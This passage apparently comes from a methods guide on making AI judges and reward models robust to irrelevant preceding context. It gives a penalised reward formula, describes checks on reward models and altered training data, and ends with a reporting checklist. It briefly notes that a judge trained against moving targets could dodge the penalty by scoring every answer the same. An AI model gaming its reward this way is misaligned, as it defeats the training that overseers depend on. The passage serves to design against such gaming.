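$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big|S(i,c) - \bar S_0(i)\big|,$$

where $S(i,c)$ is the score after the irrelevant context, $\bar S_0(i)$ is the original judge's average score in fresh contexts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The targets $\bar S_0(i)$ should stay fixed during training. If they moved with the judge, it could avoid the penalty by giving every answer the same score. Fixed targets also preserve the original judge's mistakes, so $R_{\text{task}}$ has to reward agreement with known correct grades.

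A reward model that supplies $R_{\text{task}}$ may have the same weakness. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that adding "I am a woman." before otherwise identical responses changes reward models' preferences. Developers should therefore test the reward model for leakage before using it to train another model.

The altered training examples need checking too. *DynaCF* (2026) changes superficial features of responses with fixed rules and keeps only versions close to the original, so maths and code examples, for instance, must keep their numbers. The equivalent check for leakage is that the added exchange places no requirement on the answer. The final test should use kinds of exchanges that did not appear in training.

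### What to report

- The judge's exact model version, provider, prompt template, rubric and temperature, and the code that extracts its verdicts. A change to any of these makes it a different judge.
- The full text of everything the judge could read before each item.
- The numbers of items, context texts and runs, and the unit of resampling.
- The mean shift with its interval, and the flip rate next to the noise floor in each context.
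- For reward models, changes in level and margin.
- Results for the neutral exchange, and for each cue without an earlier exchange.
- The share of unreadable verdicts in each condition.
- The main tests and equivalence limits, with proof that the experimenter chose them before collecting data.
- The dates of the runs and the anchor scores over that period.
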